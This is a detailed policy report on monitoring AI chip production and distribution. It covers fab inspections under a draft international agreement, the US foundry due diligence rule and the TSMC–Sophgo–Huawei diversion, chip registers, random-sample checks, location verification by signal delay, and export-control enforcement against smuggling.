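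Article VI of the draft agreement requires any plant that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body declares that acceptable tracking is in place. A governing council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would let countries replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but it would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible everywhere.

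Stopping AI chip production would remove the need to track new chips, but some monitoring would still be needed. A fab could keep making phone chips on the same lines, so inspectors would have to confirm that it made no AI chips. Satellite images and electricity data can confirm that AI chip production has stopped only if the whole fab closes, which would also end its phone chip production. Barnett and colleagues propose a wider moratorium on cutting-edge chips, partly because rival states could check compliance without entering each other's plants.

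The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks because they share authors. Scher is an author of four of the five proposals published since Baker's, and Barnett is an author of three, including the one Scher did not work on. The proposals' central argument, that a few plants are easier to monitor than many, does not depend on who makes it. But the estimates of readiness come from a small group of researchers and would benefit from review by people who run fabs.

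### Who would inspect, and what states would gain

Under the INF Treaty, each country inspected the other directly, while the Chemical Weapons Convention uses an international organisation. The draft AI agreement combines the two approaches. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, and the United States and China would lead the governing council and could gather their own evidence. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring chip plants to an unwritten annex.

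Direct inspection might give each government more confidence in the results, but it would put a rival's engineers in the fab. An international organisation could choose inspectors from countries without a competing chip industry, but few people outside the industry know how a leading-edge fab works. For reviews of chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small team of experts from each country, working under strict information security.

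The number of inspectors should be manageable. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, while Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. Neither count appears to include every HBM and packaging plant. If 50 plants each had a permanent team of 30, the INF limit, the inspectorate would need 1,500 people. For comparison, the IAEA makes about 2,900 inspections a year. Permanent inspectors are already normal in some industries. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors present.

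Joining would give states access to chips, because the draft agreement presumes approval for AI chip sales between members and denial for sales to anyone else. For China, this would be a large change from current US export controls, which restrict the chips it can buy. Chip-making machines would be harder to sell, even between members, because the governing council would have to approve each transfer unanimously. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule by how long the machines last, since a country could join, build its own supply chain with imported machines and then withdraw.

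Members would also learn whether rivals were secretly producing chips, which may matter more to governments than trade. That benefit depends on the quality of the inspections. A state that doubts they would detect a rival's hidden fab has less reason to open its own fabs to inspectors.

### Secrecy, disruption and sovereignty

A fab's most valuable secrets include its process recipes, which are the settings and sequence of steps that determine how well its chips work. Customers' designs are also confidential, and a foundry that exposed them could lose business. Inspectors can do much of their work without seeing either. They can count machines with the control screens covered, read lot and mask numbers, and compare the totals with deliveries.

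Yield is harder to keep confidential. Competitors could use it to judge costs and technical progress, but inspectors need it to find hidden dies. As a compromise, the inspectorate could see the test results on site and tell governments only whether the account balanced. Governments would then have to trust its judgement, and the United States and China might refuse to do so in a dispute. The draft agreement supports independent checks by both countries, so it would probably create pressure to share more. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks.

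The history of arms control is somewhat encouraging. Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But a location is much less useful to a commercial rival than a manufacturing recipe, so these examples are better evidence about military secrecy than about trade secrets.

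Contamination is a concern because a speck of dust can ruin a die. Fabs already let technicians and equipment engineers into their cleanrooms in protective suits, and trained inspectors could follow the same rules. Inspectors could also do much of their work through windows, on cameras or outside the cleanroom. Wafers normally stay in sealed carriers, so inspectors could check a carrier's identity without opening it. Operators would worry more about instruments attached to their machines. The equipment maker would have to confirm that the instruments didn't affect production, and inspectors would need seals to show whether anyone had tampered with them.

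Stopping the machines to count inventory would be very expensive. Baker cites an IAEA account in which up to ten inspectors take 7 to 14 days to check the inventory of a large nuclear plant, and such checks usually involve a shutdown. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025, or about $87 million a day. Stopping all those lines for 7 days would delay or lose about $610 million of revenue, and stopping them for 14 days would double that. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can measure fab output without interrupting production, and he acknowledges that the costs could otherwise be much higher.

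A stocktake does not have to stop the fab. The operator could save a copy of the lot records at an agreed time, and inspectors could then look for a random selection of carriers while the machines kept running. If a fab had 1,200 carriers in process and 60 of their entries were false, checking 59 carriers at random would find at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Inspectors would have to locate the carriers quickly, before the operator could correct the records or move the wafers.

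Taiwan's status is a more serious obstacle. Most of TSMC's leading fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which has no seat at the United Nations. China would almost certainly object if Taiwan joined as a separate state, while Taiwan would object, and the United States probably would too, if China signed on Taiwan's behalf. Leaving Taiwan out would be unworkable because the draft agreement would normally bar members from selling it chip-making machines.

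The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that dates from 1971 and includes the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC's fabs without settling Taiwan's legal status. But China would have more at stake than it does in the nuclear inspections. It would presumably want to send its own inspectors, or at least see the findings, and Taiwan could see Chinese inspectors as a security threat.

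The burden would also fall unevenly on the United States and China. Most inspections of leading-edge production would take place in Taiwan and South Korea, at plants making chips that American companies design and mostly buy. China has fewer advanced fabs, but inspectors there could learn how it makes chips despite US export controls and which foreign machines it still depends on. Washington could use that information to tighten the controls, so Chinese leaders might see fab inspections as intelligence gathering.

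Limits on machine sales would add to the imbalance. Because the council must approve each transfer unanimously, the United States could keep EUV machines out of China for as long as the agreement lasted. Scher and colleagues say that the United States would also give up its technological lead in AI. Easier chip sales would partly compensate China, but a country that wants to make its own chips may not accept permanent dependence on imports. Negotiators could offer gradual access to machines in exchange for stricter inspections, although the draft does not provide for this.

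Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. The technical case for inspecting chip plants is much stronger than the evidence that the United States, China and the governments that host the plants would consent. Wasil and colleagues expect consent to depend on how much governments distrust each other and how seriously they take the risks of AI.

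Baker's history of arms control suggests starting with a weaker system. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed less intrusive ones, and the IAEA gained much of its authority to look for undeclared sites only after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. For chips, governments could begin with declarations of machines and occasional visits to packaging plants, under rules that let them add gate monitors and surprise inspections later. This system would miss a lot at first, but it would let fab operators find out, before the stakes rose, whether inspectors could work without spoiling wafers or leaking secrets.

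## Licensing chip designers, foundries and packaging firms

An inspector who counts every wafer correctly may still not know who will use the chips, because the foundry often doesn't know either. A foundry works from a customer's design and delivers to an address the customer gives. It knows which process it used, how large each die is and how many it made, but it relies largely on the customer's word for the chip's performance, purpose and final owner. US export controls now require foundries to check some of what customers tell them.

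BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, describes how hard it can be for a foundry to know what chip it is helping to make and for whom. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file, the foundry would find it hard to judge how powerful the finished chip will be. The foundry knows even less when another company packages the chip. A customer can order a die that looks modest by itself, then pay an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the US performance limit. The customer may also be a shell company buying for someone else.

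### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC die inside. TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported later that month that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

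Estimates of the number of dies differ. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials estimated it at more than 2 million, all held by Huawei. A month later, Reuters cited an estimate of nearly 3 million by Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND. Neither figure comes from published order records, so the true number could be well outside this range.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. In November 2024, according to Reuters, the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 others to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them goods under US control. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) quotes BIS as saying that it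 listed the group for helping to develop advanced chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, though the department had not yet announced one. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion maximum would imply orders worth about $500 million. That is roughly $170 to $250 per die, depending on which estimate of the number of dies is right.

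CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* presents the diversion as an example of Chinese firms using shell companies and design firms as intermediaries. Sophgo designed and sold its own chips, so a large order from it would have looked much less suspicious than one from an empty shell.

### Would a capacity comparison have caught it?

Capacity accounting would almost certainly not have flagged Sophgo's orders at TSMC. TSMC recorded the wafers, charged for them and could have declared every one, so a material balance at the fab would have shown no gap. Sophgo was also a lawful, identified customer until January 2025, so a verifier who took its orders at face value would have counted them as legitimate demand.

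The quantity was small for TSMC too. With the 814 mm² die and 44% yield used in earlier examples, 2 to 3 million good dies would take about 72,000 to 108,000 wafers, or 2–3% of the 3.83 million advanced logic wafers estimated earlier for 2025. TSMC also apparently made the dies over more than one year.

A verifier would have found it more useful to compare the orders with what Sophgo could plausibly sell. Even at two dies per chip, 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips. AMD, a far better-known designer, would take more than two years to ship that many at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2025. The verifier could reasonably have asked Sophgo who was buying the chips.

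TSMC knew the size of Sophgo's orders but did not have Sophgo's sales records, which a customer buying for someone else could invent. Records from HBM suppliers and packaging firms would be harder to fake. If Sophgo had bought no memory for a million AI chips, either someone else must have been finishing them or the dies must have had another purpose. A verifier who checks these records is applying capacity accounting to the customer instead of the plant.

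### The January 2025 rule

BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule in the same month that it listed Sophgo. The rule applies to plants in Taiwan and South Korea because BIS claims authority, under its foreign direct product rules, over chips made with American technology, software or tools, wherever the fab is. Making advanced chips requires them.

In earlier guidance, BIS told foundries to investigate any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limit, and the guidance didn't help foundries with those. The new rule relies on the process used to make the chip, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the package, which the foundry and packager can work out together.

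The rule covers logic dies made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, whose channels rise above the wafer's surface. BIS presumes that every such die is a controlled data-centre chip in category 3A090.a. Unless someone overcomes that presumption, the foundry or packaging firm must follow that category's licensing rules, even if the die is for a phone.

A foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on BIS's approved list or meets its test for an authorized designer. If neither applies, the foundry can package the chip itself and attest that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry must do this packaging outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. An approved OSAT can make the same attestation about a chip it packages. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors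 for transfers in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

Neither company has to count real transistors. It calculates an approximate number for each die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Suppose it is 100 million. A 200 mm² die then counts as 20 billion transistors and passes, but two in one package count as 40 billion and fail. A foundry that ships the dies elsewhere for packaging would see only the 20-billion-transistor die, so BIS wants a packager it trusts. The 814 mm² die would count as 81 billion and fail by itself. The formula tends to overcount because it uses the highest density the process allows, so a designer gains nothing by claiming a sparse layout.

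### Approved and authorized companies

BIS's original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. Its list of approved OSATs has 24, including packaging specialists such as Amkor and ASE and chipmakers that also package chips, such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel. To join either list, a company must describe its ownership, its government and military ties and the chips it expects to handle. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. A committee of US agencies then examines its compliance record and its ability to prevent diversion. A company can't join if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5.

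Approval means that BIS accepts a designer's own account of its chips' performance. It doesn't exempt the chips from export controls, and exporters still need licences to send Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips to China.

An authorized designer qualifies without this review. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies and partners. It can't be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there, and it must agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. BIS originally planned to restrict this status from 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that, only designers that have applied for approval can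 keep the status, and only for 180 days.

Every quarter, the foundry reports the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it sold to each authorized designer, with product names and quantities. It also submits a form with 21 questions about the designer, including whether the company lacks a website or shares an address with a military facility, whether the order quantity is inconsistent with the company's size, and whether the buyer is paying more than the market price. Any "yes" that the foundry can't explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead.

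Foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, so their reports leave out the largest AI chip companies. As a result, BIS can't calculate a foundry's total AI chip output from the reports. BIS can impose reporting on an approved company that raises security concerns, but the January rule doesn't routinely require it.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders, because Sophgo is a Chinese company and could not have qualified as approved or authorized. TSMC or an approved OSAT could have cleared the die only by attesting that the finished package was under the limit. A large AI die with HBM would almost certainly have exceeded it, in which case TSMC would have needed a licence. But a company with headquarters in an allied country, a convincing website and a hidden Chinese owner could still pass as authorized before any US official had vetted it.

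### What changed in November 2026

BIS released another interim final rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Much of it concerns shipments to particular countries and remote use of data centres, but it also tightens the rules for foundries and OSATs.

Foundries and OSATs can no longer use the transistor attestations to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries, according to National Law Review (2026). This is the most important change for manufacturers. The restriction covers Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS uses for national-security, missile and arms-embargo concerns, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Designers in all these countries generally have to be approved or authorized instead.

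Foundries have to check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A German design firm with a Singaporean parent would lose the attestation option, as would a Singaporean firm with a German parent.

The November rule also adds a requirement that a foundry or OSAT have a licence to transfer a controlled data-centre chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says the earlier controls covered exports to about 40 countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another prohibited country.

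Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5, most notably in Israel, can't qualify as authorized. Israeli designers of advanced AI chips therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The headquarters test dates from January 2025, but failing it now has much greater consequences.

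The table below summarises the position after the November rule. It assumes that authorized designers meet the deadline for seeking approval.

| Designer | Advanced die for a package under the transistor limit | Controlled data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Presumption does not apply | Ordinary destination and end-use rules |
| Authorized | Presumption does not apply | Ordinary destination and end-use rules, with quarterly reports |
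| Neither, with no link to the restricted countries | Foundry or approved OSAT can attest to the count | Licence needed for every destination |
| Neither, located in a restricted country or with its ultimate parent there | Attestation no longer available, so the die stays presumed controlled | Licence needed for every destination |

The last row includes Chinese designers of ordinary advanced chips. CSIS had advised them to move their packaging to approved OSATs outside China, which could then attest that the chips were below the limit. The November rule removes that option, so a Chinese phone-chip designer now faces the same presumption as a designer of large AI processors, and neither can apply for approval.

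### One order from design to package

Suppose a Dutch start-up wants 50,000 AI chips. Each needs HBM and two 400 mm² dies made on a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. The start-up tells the foundry what the chip is for, how fast it will run and who owns the company, and classifies the chip as a controlled data-centre product.

The foundry's process is finer than 16 nanometres, so the presumption applies. The foundry checks that the start-up is headquartered in the Netherlands, which is in an eligible country group, and that the start-up's ultimate parent is not in an embargoed country. It then completes the form. If the start-up has only twelve employees, the foundry should ask why such a small company needs 50,000 chips, perhaps by requesting the start-up's contracts with its buyers. Once the foundry resolves any red flags, the start-up counts as authorized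 and its own classification can stand. BIS doesn't have to approve the order first.

Next, the foundry makes at least 100,000 good dies and sends them to an approved OSAT in Taiwan. A licence exception can cover this transfer, because it allows companies to move controlled chips for manufacturing if an approved or authorized firm designed them. The OSAT packages the dies with memory. Each finished package has 80 billion transistors under the rule's formula. The OSAT doesn't need to attest to that number, since the designer's status has already overcome the presumption. The chip remains controlled, and whoever exports it must follow the rules for its destination.

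At the end of the quarter, the foundry sends BIS the form, the product name and the quantity it sold. The OSAT doesn't send a matching quarterly report. If the foundry made 110,000 good dies and the OSAT received only 100,000, the foundry's report might show BIS a sale of 110,000 dies but not that 10,000 had gone elsewhere. Requiring both companies to report quantities would let BIS see the gap.

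Suppose the start-up's parent is Malaysian and the order is for a smaller chip, with one 200 mm² die and no HBM. Before November, an approved OSAT could have cleared the chip by attesting that it had 20 billion transistors. After November, even with that attestation, the foundry must treat the chip as controlled and obtain a licence unless BIS approves the designer or the designer qualifies as authorized.

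A similar designer with no link to any restricted country could still use the attestation. The foundry would then report the process and die area, and the OSAT would confirm how many advanced logic dies were in the package. BIS could compare the two companies' records later, but when the chip shipped it would be relying mostly on the OSAT's confirmation.

### Costs and enforcement

The broad presumption is costly for companies that don't make AI chips. CSIS notes that the January rule covers chips with many other uses, and that a foundry could lose an export just because it can't get a reliable attestation. It expects fabs to bear the heaviest compliance burden. One of the analysis's two authors is a former TSMC lawyer, who brings experience of the industry but perhaps also some sympathy for it.

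BIS expected a much smaller burden. It predicted 375 more licence applications a year, plus 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems far too short to trace a designer's owners and resolve red flags, though it may be long enough to copy a product name into a report. The estimate also leaves out orders that a foundry refuses or delays because it is unsure about a customer.

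Some of the burden falls on packaging firms. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging in China, even at plants belonging to approved OSATs. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the November changes will hurt Samsung's foundry and local packaging companies, which had used the approved-OSAT option to quickly handle orders from designers in other countries. According to 이, the US aims to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad.

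The argument for accepting these costs is that a mistake is hard to reverse. Huawei already had the dies by the time TechInsights opened the Ascend processor, and a later fine could not get them back. BIS also reports persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It argues that foundries are the best place to collect information about the much larger number of designers and packagers, because few foundries can make the controlled chips. Companies had also asked BIS for clearer instructions on how to check a chip's performance.

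It is less certain that BIS can use all this information. CSIS doubts that the agency has the capacity to enforce its new rules and expects companies to keep finding ways around them. The extension of the April deadline is some evidence of limited capacity, because BIS needed more time to review designers even before the November rule gave more of them a reason to apply.

The transistor test looks easier to justify than the test of a designer's headquarters because it measures a property of the chip and two companies can check it. The headquarters test blocks an honest Israeli designer that BIS hasn't yet reviewed, but may let through a dishonest one in an allied country. Faster reviews would reduce both problems but would require more staff at BIS.

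### Licensing a transaction or a plant

The US system licenses transactions, with BIS deciding whether a particular chip may go to a particular place or customer, or setting conditions for shipping it without a licence. BIS lists approved designers and packaging firms (OSATs), but not foundries. TSMC and Samsung are listed only because they also package chips. A foundry doesn't need BIS's permission to operate, and the January rule doesn't require it to declare its machines or total wafer output.

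A plant licence would work more like the ones for disc factories, which covered production at a fixed address and let inspectors arrive without notice. BIS can already review approved OSATs on site, but it approves whole companies, which may have several plants, and approval doesn't limit what any plant makes.

Licensing transactions and licensing plants would each miss something that the other could catch. An official who licenses transactions learns about the customer for a declared order but may never hear of wafers the foundry leaves out of its records. An inspector who licenses a plant can compare its machines with its output, but would have found Sophgo's wafers properly recorded at TSMC. To catch both hidden wafers and disguised buyers, the plant's licence would have to require a full account of its wafers and proof of who was buying the chips.

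The penalties also differ. If a government refuses a transaction, the foundry loses one order, whereas suspending a plant's licence would stop production for every customer, including phone makers that had done nothing wrong. A government might hesitate to suspend the licence of a leading TSMC fab, so it would also need smaller penalties, such as a ban on new AI chip orders.

The United States can restrict chips from foreign fabs because they depend on American technology, but the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and other host countries would normally license the plants. An international agreement could require these governments to do so and let outside inspectors check compliance with the licence conditions. Host governments would have to police some of their most valuable companies, and other members of the agreement would want evidence that they were willing to suspend a licence.

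## Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre

An export licence names the company that is supposed to use a chip, but the official who grants the licence doesn't see where the chip ends up. To find out, a verifier needs a record of each chip and a way to check that record against the hardware. Export controllers need this for chips sold abroad, and inspectors under an international agreement would need it for every AI chip in the member countries.

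### From final test to the shredder

At final test, the packaging company could give each working chip a serial number and enter it in a central register, along with the chip's model and first owner. A printed number is easy to copy or scrape off. A secret key stored inside the chip is a safer identifier, because a verifier can send the chip a challenge that can only be answered with that key.

The chips then go to a server maker, and often to a distributor and a freight company, before they reach the data centre. At each handover, the sender lists the serial numbers it sent and the recipient lists the ones it received. Suppose a distributor sends 800 chips and the data centre receives 792, a difference of one server if each server holds eight chips. The verifier then knows which eight chips to look for and which companies to ask.

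The exporter adds the licence number before shipment, but a register built from licences alone would include chips that were never shipped and miss some that were. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that exporters had shipped only a very small quantity of H200s to China, although BIS had approved roughly $10 billion of licences for the chip, according to Legis1 (2026). Other exports need no individual licence. BIS has announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies may receive AI chips in the country without one.

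The cap on H200 exports to China also requires good shipment records. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters measure the 50% limit against chips shipped to US customers for use in the United States. An H200 that an American company installs in Malaysia would not count towards the US total, so the exporter has to know where its American customers put their chips.

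When chips arrive, the data-centre operator records the server and rack that hold each one, and updates the entry whenever a technician moves or replaces a chip. If the operator resells a chip, it should remain responsible for it until the buyer confirms receipt. Otherwise a chip could disappear during the sale, and each owner could blame the other. When a chip is retired, an inspector would have to confirm its identity and watch it being destroyed, as with the rejected dies at a fab.

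Governments are a long way from having such a register. TechSpot reported in 2025 that BIS had no information on where exported AI chips were. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal that would provide some of this information. Exporters would have a month to tell BIS about any transaction that moved more than 100 controlled items to a foreign place or owner. Because an item can be a whole server, a sale of 100 eight-chip servers, containing 800 chips, could go unreported.

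### Checking the register by random sample

Nobody could inspect every AI chip in the world. Yonadav Shavit, a researcher whose work Baker cites, proposed in 2023 that a verifier keep a register of chips and inspect a random sample. The number of checks follows from the IAEA formula already applied to rejected dies:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is now the number of chips in the register and d is the number of those that are absent. If 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips are absent and the verifier accepts a 5% chance (β) of missing them all, the formula gives about 300 checks. Each check has a 1% chance of landing on an absent chip, so there is about a 5% chance that all 300 land on chips that are present.

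| Chips absent from a register of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing, not on the size of the register. A verifier looking for 10,000 missing chips among a million would still need only about 300 checks. Sampling therefore remains practical as the stock of chips grows, but it is a poor way to find a small theft.

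If all 300 sampled chips are in place, the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 1,000 chips on the whole register are absent, though some may still be missing. If three of the sampled chips are absent, the best estimate for the whole register is 1,000 absent chips, but the true number could plausibly be from about 200 to 2,900.

The verifier has to draw the sample from the whole register. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 20 data centres and all 1,000 absent chips are registered at one of them. A random sample of 300 will include about 15 chips from each site, and the chance of finding at least one absent chip is still about 95%. An inspector who saves on travel by picking three sites at random and checking 100 chips at each has only a 15% chance of visiting the site with the absent chips.

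Honest operators will have some chips missing too. If 1% of chips were away for repair on the day of the check, a sample of 300 would include about three of them. The inspector would then have to find their serial numbers in the repair company's records. The operator also shouldn't learn which chips are in the sample until the inspector is on site, because a few days' notice might be enough to bring missing chips back.

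Sampling can't detect chips that were never in the register. To detect those, the verifier depends on the production accounts at the fab and packaging plant. Under an international agreement, the largest gap might be among older chips, since owners would have to declare millions they bought before the register existed.

### Visits, video and signal delay

The sampling formula assumes that an inspector can tell whether a chip is present. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares three ways to check this for export controls. The report, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could implement in about a year.

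On-site visits give the strongest evidence. An inspector can count the servers, open a few and read the chips' identifiers. But visits take a lot of labour and money, so Avellar would keep them for high-risk exports. Scher and Thiergart, who consider inspections under an international agreement, say that governments could start them immediately if inspectors had physical access to the data centres.

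In a directed video inspection, the auditor remotely tells someone at the data centre where to walk and what to show. This avoids travel, but the operator controls the camera. Avellar warns that an operator could stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed. Asking for unexpected views makes staging harder, but it is unclear how long this will work as video generators improve.

The remaining method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal had to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer.

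An owner can delay the chip's reply, making the chip look farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore considers the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. The precision may be good enough, since the 600 km circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but no part of China, the main concern of US export controllers. The method would be much less useful close to the Chinese border.

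IAPS concludes that software alone could probably verify a chip's location at fairly low cost. However, the check depends on the security of the chip's key, because someone who extracted the key could have another machine respond in the chip's place. Chips that are broken or sitting in a crate or warehouse don't respond at all, so a missing response is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion.

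| Method | Relative cost | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Sampled chips are present, and the number of servers matches the record | Too expensive for routine use |
| Directed video | Medium | Much the same, if the video is genuine | The operator controls what the camera sees |
| Signal delay | Low | A running chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Chips in transit or storage don't answer |

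Avellar suggests using signal delay for routine checks, and sending an inspector or asking for a video when the results look odd. This makes sense because signal delay is a cheap way to check every running chip, and the more expensive inspections and videos can settle doubtful cases. None of these checks would show who is using a chip over the internet.

### Eleven officers abroad

BIS currently relies on end-use checks, some before it grants a licence and some after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how the checks work. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer visits the site to see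 whether the goods are there and being used properly.

The officer recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or, if something prevented a proper check, unverified. Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The results can't be used to estimate how common diversion is, because specialists chose the cases without a common method. One searched transactions from the past year, another from the past five. They went through millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets.

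Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing on 24 February 2026 that BIS had only 11 export control officers conducting checks overseas (*RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). She was arguing for her own bill to increase the number, which would post officers to US diplomatic missions, according to FDD Action (2026). But the figure is plausible, since Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald puts the worldwide total at about 1,500 checks a year for all controlled products, some of them carried out by special agents and visiting teams.

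The inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024, against about 9.35 million exports, or one for every 14,600. Most of those exports were presumably ordinary goods, so BIS must have checked sensitive items at a higher rate. BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to put a company with a bad result on the agency's watch list, and managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

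Host governments can also delay checks. Beijing allowed none for more than two years, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. In October 2022, BIS announced that such delays could count against the unchecked companies, as Axelrod (2023), then its head of enforcement, told Congress. The number of checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which looks like a response to the new policy. A government that hosts the data centres of several large importers would lose a lot if those importers could no longer buy American chips.

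BIS may soon have more staff. Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, and Kessler has asked for a further increase to $450 million, which he said would pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers. Avellar doubts that even this would give BIS enough resources for its work.

### Smuggling cases

*US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, said at the February hearing, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling." In October 2023, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described underground markets in China for small quantities of AI chips. According to Grunewald, CNAS later estimated that smugglers had probably brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024. It would take 12,500 eight-chip servers to hold 100,000 chips.

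Peters (2026) told the committee about recent indictments in Texas and Florida for smuggling AI chips and exporting them without a licence. The following month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At $50,000 a chip, the price Grunewald's estimates imply, each billion dollars would buy about 20,000 chips. An earlier indictment, from November 2025, alleges that smugglers sent chips through third countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. These are all allegations, and a court may find that the defendants moved fewer chips or none.

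In both cases, a register should have held traces of the alleged quantities or routes. A buyer in Thailand would have confirmed receipt of particular serial numbers, and checking a sample of those chips would have shown that many were missing. Without a register, investigators have relied on other leads. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some suspect shipments of AI servers. A tracker in the packaging can show that a crate went to the wrong country, but it can't follow the servers once they are unpacked. In at least one case, BIS acted after a technology blog alerted it, according to a committee statement summarised by Citizen Portal. TechInsights likewise found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor without help from customs.

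Congress may create rewards for such tips. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which still needed the House's approval. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would receive 10–30% of the fines collected, the same share that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. An informant inside one of these networks could receive tens of millions of dollars.

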